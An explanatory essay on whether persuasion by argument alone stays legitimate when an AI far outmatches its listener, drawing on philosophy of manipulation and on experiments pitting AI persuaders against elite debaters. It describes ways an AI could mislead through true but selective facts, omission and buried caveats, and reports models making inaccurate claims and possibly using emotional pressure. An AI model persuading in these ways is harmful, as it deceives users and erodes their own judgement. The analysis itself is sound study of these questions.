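# Is Persuasion by Argument Still Legitimate When the AI Far Outmatches the Listener?

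## What purely argumentative persuasion is, and why AI raises a question about it

Purely argumentative persuasion means trying to change someone's mind only by offering reasons and evidence, without threats, lies, flattery or emotional pressure. Philosophers more often call it rational persuasion, and they usually treat it as the legitimate way to change a belief because it respects the other person's judgement. That view rests on experience with human speakers. Some people argue much better than others, but even the best talk, type and remember at roughly human rates. AI systems can work much faster, so philosophers and AI researchers now have to ask whether persuading by reasons alone is still fair when an AI supplies them far faster than the listener can assess them, and perhaps argues far better than the listener can.

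For example, a city council might propose to charge drivers for entering the centre. A resident who drives in twice a week is undecided. She spends a quarter of an hour in a text chat with an AI that a campaign for the charge has put online. It begins by telling her that it is an AI and will argue for the charge. It cites figures on traffic, air quality and shop sales, and answers each of her doubts. It says nothing false and doesn't pressure her, and she can close the chat whenever she likes. By the end she supports the charge and could give a neighbour her reasons, but she has checked none of them. The AI is the persuader here and the resident is the listener.

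Such an AI could make its case with published figures alone. For example, New York began charging most drivers up to $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), an anniversary announcement from the MTA, the transit authority behind the scheme, reports that traffic fell 11%, pollution in the zone fell 22%, and sales tax receipts rose more than 6%.

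### Coercion, deception and manipulation

Coercion changes a person's options. If the resident's landlord threatened to end her lease unless she signed a petition for the charge, her reasons about traffic would stay the same, but refusing would mean losing her home. Some writers use the word for almost any violation of a person's rights, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion uses a narrower sense that excludes disapproval, wheedling and emotional manipulation. Coercion is also better at producing behaviour than belief. The resident might sign and still think the charge is a bad idea.

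A deceiver tries to make someone believe something false. Lying is the obvious method, but the philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, also counts true statements that mislead, and deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion. Misleading people with statements that are each true is called paltering. For example, *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*, in the railway magazine Trains, gives two results from one MTA report. Rush-hour crossing times improved by as much as 51%, while weekday traffic speeds inside the zone rose by 4%. If an AI gave the resident only the first number so that she would think traffic was moving about 50% faster across the whole district, it would deceive her without saying anything false. The example must therefore assume not only that the AI states no falsehoods, but also that it isn't steering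 her towards a false conclusion and that it presents the 51% as the best result at the crossings.

Manipulation is much harder to define. Guilt trips, nagging and making people doubt their own judgement are everyday examples, but philosophers disagree about what they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts their accounts into three rough families. The first says that manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for instance, define it as hidden influence, which the target could not easily become aware of. The second treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention, as Iago does to Othello. The third treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the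 example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. No single account covers every case, since nagging hides nothing and tricks nobody, yet people still call it manipulative.

A campaign's AI could easily manipulate the resident by making her feel disproportionately guilty about a neighbour's asthma, or by messaging her every evening until she gave in. The AI in the example does neither, and it announced its purpose at the start, so it seems not to manipulate her on any of the three accounts. But it may still do so through its choice of facts. CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year* mentions that the MTA's own evaluation is an early view with uneven data coverage, which an advocate has little incentive to bring up. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*,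 a review of research on persuasion by language models, single out the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Some philosophers go further and hold that even sound reasons can wrong a listener.

Researchers who test AI models need a working definition of rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes it as a process with transparent goals that offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the target free to reflect. By this definition, it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's own scrutiny. A footnote sets aside the question of when rational persuasion might itself do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar distinction and calls it contentious in practice.

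The first half of that definition concerns what the persuader offers, and the AI in the example arguably satisfies it. The second half concerns what the listener can do with the offer. The evidence withstood the resident's scrutiny, but fifteen minutes of scrutiny may not be much of a test.

### Three gaps between persuader and listener

Epistemic asymmetry is a large gap between persuader and listener in knowledge, speed or skill at arguing. People tend to run the three together.

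The most familiar gap is in knowledge. Jones and Bergen point out that language models train on hundreds of billions of words, many orders of magnitude more than anyone reads in a lifetime, which gives them obscure facts and uncommon counterarguments to draw on. But patients face a knowledge gap with their doctors, as do people who take their cars to a mechanic. The listener can also know more than the model on particular points, as the resident does about her own street and bus route.

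Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI systems against elite competitive debaters in text chats about British policy. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took under a second. Over the six turns of a typical conversation, an AI system would write about 1,750 words, which a participant could read in a quarter of an hour but could hardly check.

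Skill at arguing is distinct from knowledge. It is the ability to find the reason that will move a particular person, put it well, and have an answer ready for her next objection. Conversation gives a persuader more chances to use this skill. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), the AI researcher Louis Rosenberg observes that salespeople prefer dialogue to brochures because dialogue uncovers a customer's reservations. Experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), support this. They found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

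The gaps matter separately because a listener can do different things about them. The resident could narrow the knowledge gap by looking things up and overcome the speed gap by taking a week to think. Neither would help as much with the skill gap, because if the AI has picked out considerations that she personally can't answer, she may still be unable to answer them a week later.

"Superhuman" persuasion is the ability to change minds more reliably than the most skilled humans under the same conditions. A system could meet this standard while moving most listeners only a little, as long as the best humans moved them less. Some systems already meet it in text chat, where AI has beaten champion debaters. The term covers any method of persuasion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists four possible sources of a persuasive advantage: greater knowledge, greater reasoning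 ability, stronger skills of psychological manipulation, and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries. An AI that persuaded people through the last two would be objectionable for familiar reasons. An AI that used only the first two is harder to judge.

### Plato's orator and Altman's forecast

The worry is much older than computers. In Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), the teacher of rhetoric Gorgias boasts to Socrates that when he visited the sick with his brother and other doctors, he used only rhetoric to persuade patients to accept medicine or surgery after the doctor had failed to convince them. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the assembly would choose the orator.

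Gorgias's skill supports the doctor's knowledge at the bedside, where the patient presumably gets the treatment he needs, but defeats it before the assembly. In Plato's text, Socrates challenges the second story by getting Gorgias to agree that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only before people who are ignorant of medicine. He concludes that someone without knowledge is more convincing to others without knowledge than the expert is. Gorgias defends rhetoric by comparing it to boxing. A trained boxer has no right to hit his friends, and if he does, the blame belongs to him and not to his trainer.

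Plato's orator is the more skilled persuader but knows less than the doctor. An AI may have the advantage in both skill and knowledge, so the complaint that the persuader does not know what he is talking about applies only in part. Socrates also says that rhetoric produces belief without instruction, because a speaker could not teach a crowd such important matters in a short time. That remark applies better to the resident's case, since the resident had fifteen minutes.

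Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the worry its modern form in an October 2023 post (reproduced in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). He expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and thought that strange things might follow. A system that surpasses humans at persuasion before it surpasses them at everything else looks much like Gorgias's orator. However, Altman did not specify the means, so his forecast covers an AI that persuades by manipulation as well as one that persuades by argument.

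Two years later he described a different fear to the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Altman suggested that if the whole world talks to one model, the model might subtly convince people of something without anybody intending it. Accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's intentions hardly apply to such a case. Cowen replied that in his experience as a professor, people are pretty hard to persuade.

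### How experiments measure persuasion

Researchers can measure how hard people are to persuade, and most of the experiments on AI share one design. The resident would first rate her agreement with a statement such as "the city should charge drivers to enter the centre" on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer would then assign her at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, and afterwards she would rate the statement again. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, each rating is the average of three such items, and the control group also chats with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic.

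The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually with an adjustment for where each person started. Suppose that the people who talked to the campaign's AI went from 50 to 62 on average, and that the control group went from 50 to 52. Then

effect = 62 − 52 = 10 percentage points.

The effect of persuasion is 10 points rather than 12, because two points of the movement happened without any persuasion. People's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice, and the control group measures that drift. Random assignment guards against another error, since people already leaning towards the charge might be more likely to choose to discuss it.

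A 10-point effect could come from everyone shifting slightly or from a few people shifting a long way, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also count conversions. Among people who initially opposed the stance the AI argued for, 48% ended up supporting it.

Relative figures also need to be read alongside absolute ones. In the 2025 experiments, models told to load the conversation with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, which on the scale used was 10.6 points versus 8.3. The size of an effect also depends on the control group. Akbulut and colleagues give theirs information cards that already favour one side, so their effects show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. An effect of the same size is harder to reach against that control than against a chat about nothing in particular.

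Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so some effect had probably survived, possibly a tiny one. All of these numbers also describe people who agreed to take part. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7% responded. An effect of 10 points is an estimate for the resident who stays for the full 15 minutes, and most residents might never open the chat.

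A shift in ratings does not show how the persuader caused it. The resident's move from 50 to 62 would look the same in the data if the AI had frightened her. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both how far beliefs and behaviour move and how often the model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of those cues did not consistently predict how much people changed.

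## Why argument is thought legitimate, and how it can still wrong someone

An experimenter who counts appeals to fear and guilt will detect the kinds of influence that most people already object to. If a persuader offers only reasons, most philosophers would say that the listener has no grounds for complaint, because she can assess the reasons, answer back, and refuse, and nobody keeps relevant facts from her. Few writers rely equally on all four of these conditions.

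*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley 2026), a dissertation about changing people's minds on moral questions, bases the legitimacy of argument mainly on the listener's ability to assess reasons. Persuasion succeeds only if the listener weighs the reasons and changes her mind because of them, rather than, say, to please the speaker, whereas coercion and trickery succeed as soon as the target does what the influencer wanted. Galley also borrows the philosopher Colin Marshall's idea of "rationality respect", which people show by giving each other reasons and staying open to learning from the replies, so the listener must be able to answer back.

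McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, puts more weight on the freedom to refuse. Even a good argument can't compel anyone to agree, though it may make agreeing the rational thing to do. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, focuses on access to the facts, because listeners naturally want to decide on all the evidence they would consider relevant.

The resident who chatted about the congestion charge has some of these protections more fully than others. She can refuse and answer back, though nothing she says can change which side the AI argues for. She had a brief chance to assess its figures but didn't use it. Whether she gets the relevant facts depends on what the AI leaves out.

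### Reasons offered out of distrust

In his 2014 article *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, George Tsai argues that people can wrong each other by giving good reasons at the wrong time or in the wrong way. In his main example, which Galley and McKenna both discuss, a father called Peter has a daughter, Claire, who has just won places at several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes and has another month to choose. Peter thinks she will choose badly on her own. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labour market forecasts and other evidence, all in favour of law. He makes his purpose plain, and he is not open to Claire changing his mind.

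Tsai thinks Peter treats Claire paternalistically, and gives three conditions that are together sufficient for paternalism. The persuader doubts that the listener can gather and weigh the evidence well enough for her own good. He conveys that doubt to her, directly or indirectly. And he intrudes on her deliberation, so she loses the chance to engage with the reasons independently. Tsai distinguishes the rational pressure of the reasons themselves from the pressure Peter exerts by giving them. Law school may well be the better choice, and Claire may be rational to agree, but the decision is less her own than it would have been if she had first thought it through.

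Galley replies that the three conditions come in degrees. Everyone who tries to persuade someone else must distrust that person's reasoning a little, because otherwise there would be nothing to add. If Peter thought Claire had missed one useful article, mentioned it tentatively, and listened to her answer, he would still meet all three conditions in a mild form, but it is hard to see what she could object to. Galley therefore blames details of the original example, namely Peter's excessive distrust, his forceful manner, and above all his refusal to hear reasons in return. This is a good objection to the claim that the conditions are sufficient. It does not undermine Tsai's larger point, which Galley accepts, that the way someone gives a reason can wrong the listener even when the reason is sound.

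Other critics accept that some rational persuasion is disrespectful but disagree with Tsai about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to his article, argues that the wrong lies in going against the listener's will, not in any loss of value to her life. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge. The disagreement matters for AI because a resident who opens the chat and asks for the case has little to complain about if the wrong lies in going against her will. If it lies in losing the chance to think first, she may lose that chance even though she asked.

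Tsai's point about intrusion doesn't depend on the persuader's motive, so it can apply to a campaign's chatbot. A persuader that replies as quickly as the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' chats can easily do what Peter did and fill the time the listener would have used to think for herself. The charge of distrust seems odd here, because the chatbot may have no opinion of the resident's abilities and isn't acting for her good.

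### Sound reasons with a fact left out

Breakey, a philosopher at Griffith University in Australia, describes a different wrong. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She thinks that the facts are true and that Bob would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she avoids mentioning them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and says that it occurs when five conditions hold:

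1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. She believes the thesis and thinks that reason supports it.
3. She knows of true information that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves the information out, because she worries that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect that she would leave it out.

Unlike someone who palters, Anna is not trying to make Bob believe something false. Breakey still thinks she wrongs him, for three reasons. Bob has not agreed to let her choose his evidence, and her method would stop working if he knew about it. She replaces his reasoning with her own on a matter where he is entitled to reach his own conclusion. And she weakens his control over his life, since people act on their beliefs and care about how they come to hold them. In practice, Bob's belief is also fragile, because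 he may come across the missing facts next week, and then he will probably trust Anna less.

Breakey rejects the objection that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and free to look things up, because Bob doesn't know what he doesn't know. A victim of lying could also have found the truth, and nobody thinks this excuses the liar. Breakey grants that the importance of the true belief might justify the manipulation in rare, urgent cases, but notes that in ordinary life we don't think good results are enough to justify overriding someone's consent.

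The account has limits, and three of them affect AI in ways that Breakey does not discuss. The first concerns time. A speaker with five minutes may fairly stick to the points she thinks are best. Breakey says this excuse no longer holds in long or repeated discussions, where there is eventually room for the awkward fact. An AI that writes almost instantly has hardly any such excuse. It could mention the fact but bury it in the sixth paragraph, but Breakey also counts putting information in the fine print as rational manipulation, if the aim is to suppress it.

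The fifth condition depends on whether the listener has reason to expect a one-sided case. People know that politicians, salespeople and courtroom lawyers argue for one side, so they can discount what they hear and look elsewhere. The resident's AI announced that it would argue for the charge, so it probably does not rationally manipulate her if it never mentions that the MTA's early results rest on uneven data. A general assistant that she consults for neutral advice would manipulate her by leaving out the same fact.

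The last problem is sincerity. Anna believes what she argues for, but an AI that argues for whichever conclusion its operator chooses may not believe its thesis in any sense. It would then fail the second condition, and the label would not apply. That hardly counts in the AI's favor, because sincerity was Anna's best defense, and Breakey says that avoiding one of the five conditions does not make an argument permissible.

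### Why online settings make it worse

Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas set out to show in 2024 that even the clearest cases of rational persuasion can be wrong. Their definition, which McKenna quotes and discusses, has four parts. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if

A persuades B of a view by argument when A gets B to adopt it solely by giving her reasons for it, B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons, and A intends all of this.

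Mitchell and Douglas offer these as sufficient conditions and leave open whether they are necessary. McKenna objects that the second is too narrow if it covers only reasons stated explicitly, since a nearly wordless film of a factory farm can also give its viewers reasons. But the narrowness helps Mitchell and Douglas, because if persuasion that meets such a strict definition can still be wrong, being rational isn't enough to make persuasion innocent.

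They then list the features people usually cite when condemning coercion or manipulation. An influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who has no standing to interfere. Rational persuasion can have any of these features. For example, Daphne has seen that the corner shop is unexpectedly shut but wants Charles to believe it is open. She tells him, truthfully, that it is usually open at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that it is a weekday. Charles reasons well from true evidence to a false belief. Or suppose Alice hears that Bertha, whom she barely knows, is deciding whether to end a pregnancy, and offers her excellent but unsolicited arguments. Even if Alice says nothing misleading, it isn't her place to press the matter.

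Mitchell and Douglas think that five features of online life make such wrongs more frequent or more serious. The internet contains some evidence for almost any conclusion. It connects each speaker to a huge audience. It is fast, so advice can arrive before a person has begun to think. Algorithms can match a message precisely to the people most likely to accept it. And people are less inhibited online, so strangers offer opinions that they would keep to themselves in person. Mitchell and Douglas do not claim that targeted messages are swinging elections, and they note evidence that the benefits of targeting are small.

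Their definition covers only persuaders with intentions, and they leave open whether software can wrongfully persuade anyone by itself. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Klenk's proposal that a manipulator is someone who influences others without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. A system that an operator has optimised only to change minds would seem to fit that description, whether or not it has intentions.

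### Does unequal skill matter by itself?

None of these wrongs requires a clever persuader. Peter may be no better at arguing than Claire, and Bob could be Anna's equal in every respect except that he lacks one set of facts. That leaves open whether an argument can be illegitimate simply because the speaker is far more skilled than the listener. There are at least four answers, and four cases help to separate them.

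In one case, a doctor persuades a patient to take a drug, using sound evidence that the patient could not have evaluated alone. In another, a teacher convinces a class of nine-year-olds that the earth goes round the sun. She leaves out that astronomers looked for centuries for the shift in the stars that this motion should cause, and failed to find it. In a third, the congestion charge would in fact cut traffic, and an AI that argues better than any human convinces the resident of this using only true statements. In the fourth, the charge would still cut traffic, but the operator tells the same AI to convince her that it would not. The AI again uses only true statements, and might dwell on the finding that speeds inside Manhattan's zone rose by just 4%.

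| | Doctor and patient | Teacher and child | AI that is right | Same AI, opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the means matter | Legitimate | Legitimate, unless omission is a bad means | Legitimate | Legitimate, unless it counts as deception |
| The gap itself is objectionable | Objectionable | Objectionable, unless children are an exception | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| The method must lead to truth | Legitimate if medicine is reliable | Legitimate | Legitimate only if it would do worse arguing for a falsehood | Objectionable |
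| Role and consent decide | Legitimate if the patient hears what she would want to know | Legitimate | Depends on what the listener took it to be | Legitimate for a declared advocate |

### Only the means matter

If argument is legitimate because of what it consists of, the arguer's skill should make no difference. The common contrast between argument and force is naturally read this way. Some philosophers rank forms of influence by how much pressure they exert, with coercion at the top, manipulation in the middle and rational persuasion at the bottom, exerting none. On this view, a better argument exerts no more pressure than a worse one. We also admire people who argue well, and we don't think less of a physics teacher because her explanations are unusually convincing.

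Most of the four supports of legitimacy are abilities that the listener may lack. If the doctor hands the patient a flawless statistical paper in a language she can't read, the patient receives many reasons but can't assess any of them. McKenna points out that a message may contain arguments and still persuade for some other reason, such as its fit with the listener's politics. Fluency or sheer length could work in the same way.

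A defender of the means view can accept this and appeal to the third part of Mitchell and Douglas's definition. If the patient agrees without recognising the reasons as reasons, the doctor hasn't rationally persuaded her. This reply works, but it makes legitimacy depend partly on what the listener understood, so nobody can judge the means just by checking that every statement in a transcript is true and relevant. A large gap in skill makes it likely that a listener will fail to understand an argument that passes this check.

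### The gap itself is objectionable

Some writing on paternalism suggests that the gap in competence is the problem. LSE's essay *Identity Threat* describes Tina, who takes over part of Ursula's choice of where to study because she judges herself better at choosing. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education without agreeing that Tina is entitled to guide her choices. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, similarly traces the wrong to people substituting their own supposedly better judgement for someone else's. Breakey adds that superior reasoning gives nobody the right to rule another person's thoughts.

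In all of these cases, the complaint is that someone has taken over a decision, using their better information or skill at arguing as an excuse. If a gap in knowledge or skill were wrong in itself, nobody could learn from an expert without being wronged. Galley gives the example of a lost driver who asks a petrol station attendant for directions and rightly defers completely to someone who knows the area better.

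Galley's other main example is a stronger reply. David, a university professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, gets talking to Rebecca, a waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He is about to give her the arguments from his lecture, but he decides she is incapable of following them and says nothing. Galley thinks David insults Rebecca by his silence, because he treats her as a thing to manage rather than a person who can respond to reasons. If that is right, a rule against arguing with people who reason less well would disrespect the people it protects.

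One reply is that a city can forbid campaigns to use the AI without distrusting its residents' reasoning, since it might distrust the AI or the campaigns. David refuses to argue because of what he thinks of Rebecca, whereas the city would limit a persuader because it outmatches listeners of every ability. So Galley's argument defeats the claim that the more skilled party should always keep quiet, but it doesn't rule out limits that apply to everyone.

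McKenna describes a case in which arguing across a gap does seem to wrong the listener. Craig has a chronic condition, and his doctor argues at length for a particular assistive device. The arguments are good enough that it would be rational for Craig to accept them. However, the doctor doesn't share the condition, and can say little about what the device costs or how it would fit into Craig's life. McKenna thinks the doctor disrespects Craig's autonomy by pressing the case. But this doctor also controls which treatments Craig can get. That power explains much of the wrong in the example, and his skill at arguing explains rather little. The resident's AI has no such power over her unless it also decides her benefits claim or marks her coursework.

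### The method must lead to truth

The doctor and the teacher seem easier to defend than the AI with the opposite conclusion, and an obvious explanation is that their listeners end up with true beliefs for good reasons. Several accounts of manipulation fit this explanation. Moti Gorin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls manipulation a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and uses them if they move the listener, whether or not they are good.

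On this view the AI that is right is in a more awkward position than it first appears. The same system, with the same skill, would have argued the other way if its operator had asked. If it would have succeeded equally well, the resident's true belief is a matter of luck. A small calculation makes the point. Suppose that a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an AI convinces 60 of every 100 such listeners when its claim is true and 50 when its claim is false. Someone who finds herself convinced, and knows nothing else, should then put the probability that the claim is true at

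60 / (60 + 50) ≈ 55%.

If the AI convinces 60 in both cases, the probability stays at 50%, and her being convinced is no evidence either way. On this view, the difference between the two success rates is therefore what matters. Raw skill could raise both together, making the listener easier to persuade but no better informed. This also explains why the doctor is on safer ground. Clinical trials and professional training make it harder for doctors to argue well for a useless drug than for a good one, although drug advertising shows that it isn't impossible.

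The best objection is Breakey's, that even an infallible persuader can fail to respect the listener. Anna may be right about abortion and Peter about law school, and they could still fail in this way. If reliability were enough, Anna could hide any fact that Bob would misread. Some philosophers defend something close to this. Stephen John argues that scientists reporting well-established findings about climate change may sometimes give an estimate more precise than the evidence supports, if a more honest one would lead a policymaker to ignore them. McKenna thinks this might be defensible given the stakes of climate change but doubts that it generalises. John also holds that people who reject science tend to suspect scientists of serving their own interests. Concealment is likely to increase that suspicion.

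The objection shows that leading people to the truth isn't enough to make a method legitimate, but it doesn't show that this is unnecessary. A method that works equally well for true and false claims still seems a poor way to inform anyone. The view also helps less with questions of value. There is a true answer to whether the charge would cut traffic, but there may not be one in the same sense to whether cleaner air is worth the cost to commuters.

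### Role and consent

Patricia Greenspan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. If we apply this to argument, the same speech can be acceptable from a salesperson but a betrayal from a friend. Breakey's fifth condition is similar. Jurors, for example, know that rules keep some evidence from them, so a lawyer who follows those rules doesn't manipulate them by leaving it out.

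This view yields the most detailed verdicts on the four cases. The patient expects medical expertise, but she also expects to hear anything her doctor knows that she would find relevant, because the doctor needs her informed consent. Breakey thinks these two expectations can conflict, so even a sincere doctor may manipulate a patient by keeping to the science. The teacher's omissions are easier to defend, because children usually accept that teachers will decide what to leave out and have a weaker claim to decide for themselves. Breakey prefers to call this "rational curation". David Godden, whom Breakey cites, sensibly proposes that interference with what people learn should leave them able to understand and endorse it later. The astronomy lesson passes this test easily, since any of the children may one day read about the missing shift in the stars and learn that it was too small for early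 instruments to detect.

In the two AI cases, whether the AI wrongs the resident depends on how its role is labelled, not on whether its conclusion is true. If she took it for a neutral adviser, it would wrong her by pressing a one-sided case for the charge, even though the charge would cut traffic. If the same AI openly worked for the other side, it would not wrong her by arguing that the charge would fail. Some readers will think a view with this result must be mistaken, but we accept something similar in court, where a defence lawyer may argue well for a guilty defendant and a judge may not.

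It is harder to say what the resident has agreed to. A label tells her which side the AI is on, and Breakey reasons that a listener who knows this can be on her guard and seek out other sources. That holds only if she can correct for the one-sidedness. People have dealt with human salespeople and canvassers all their lives and know roughly how much to discount what they say. They have little experience of a persuader that never runs out of replies, and they can't tell from the chat how badly it outmatches them. Someone can consent to hear an advocate while badly underestimating its skill, so a label that gives fair warning about a human canvasser may not do so about an AI.

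## How far AI now out-argues people

Researchers measure how far AI outdoes people who try to persuade the same listeners. No experiment directly measures how badly an AI outmatches the listener, because the listener isn't trying to win anything. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, released by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues in June 2026 and later revised, is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, and it included the elite debaters. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 listeners took part in 18,978 text conversations, and 295 people served as human persuaders.

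In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy. Listeners earned about £12 an hour, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They could leave after the second turn, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told the models to lead with information because the 2025 study of 19 models had found that approach the most persuasive.

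### The human opponents

The first group of human persuaders was ordinary crowd workers. To find better ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people argued with 2,634 listeners over three weeks, and they invited roughly the top tenth back. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the proposals they expected to argue best, and every other group then had to argue the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

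In the table, a group's effect is its percentage-point shift compared with the control chat, and AI's lead is how much further the AI moved people.

| Human group | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
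| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £10 a conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

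Preparation and money seem to have helped the humans, since the groups with more of both generally did better. The exception was the canvassers, who earned the most per hour but did worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because their job doesn't involve typing to strangers.

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's. AI also led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

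AI's lead depended somewhat on the listener. It was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable. The lead was only slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue beforehand, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The debaters who returned for the second experiment had eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and reopen their own old transcripts to see how far each conversation had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Compared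 with the AI in the same experiment, debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. The models didn't keep to the word limit, so the researchers adjusted it daily to bring the overall average to 51. The coached debaters matched this restricted AI, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

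This result probably bears more on legitimacy than the leads in the table do. It suggests that the AI's advantage came more from delivering more material in the same 15 minutes than from finding better arguments. The claim counts and listeners' ratings are consistent with this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI lowered listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by about half as much.

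The explanation has gaps, though. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more, and they did not vary the number of claims by itself. The coaching figures also fit the explanation poorly. If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% rise, the coached debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as they did and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides claims helped them.

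A persuader who makes more claims does not necessarily make more true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. Listeners barely noticed inaccuracy (the correlation was about 0.05, where 0 would mean no relationship). This is worse news for someone like the resident with the congestion charge than the size of the effect, since she too had only the chat to go on.

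### Donations, and what lasted

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, so this was familiar work for them. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

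In the June analysis, the AI raised giving by 17.2 pence per listener over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI's effect was nearly three times as large, and the revised version puts the ratio above three. Any such ratio is unreliable because the canvassers' effect was only just distinguishable from zero. The 10.8 pence difference between the two effects is more reliable.

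It is less clear that the AI did this by argument. Its instructions covered only information about impact, yet listeners rated it above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and commitment escalation (getting someone to agree to something small before asking for more). But listeners who liked a conversation may have rated everything about it highly. The transcripts might settle whether it did, but the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, lets the researchers publish only 24 examples. The institute limits publication because the chats often contain personal data and because transcripts marked with their results could be used to train persuasive models.

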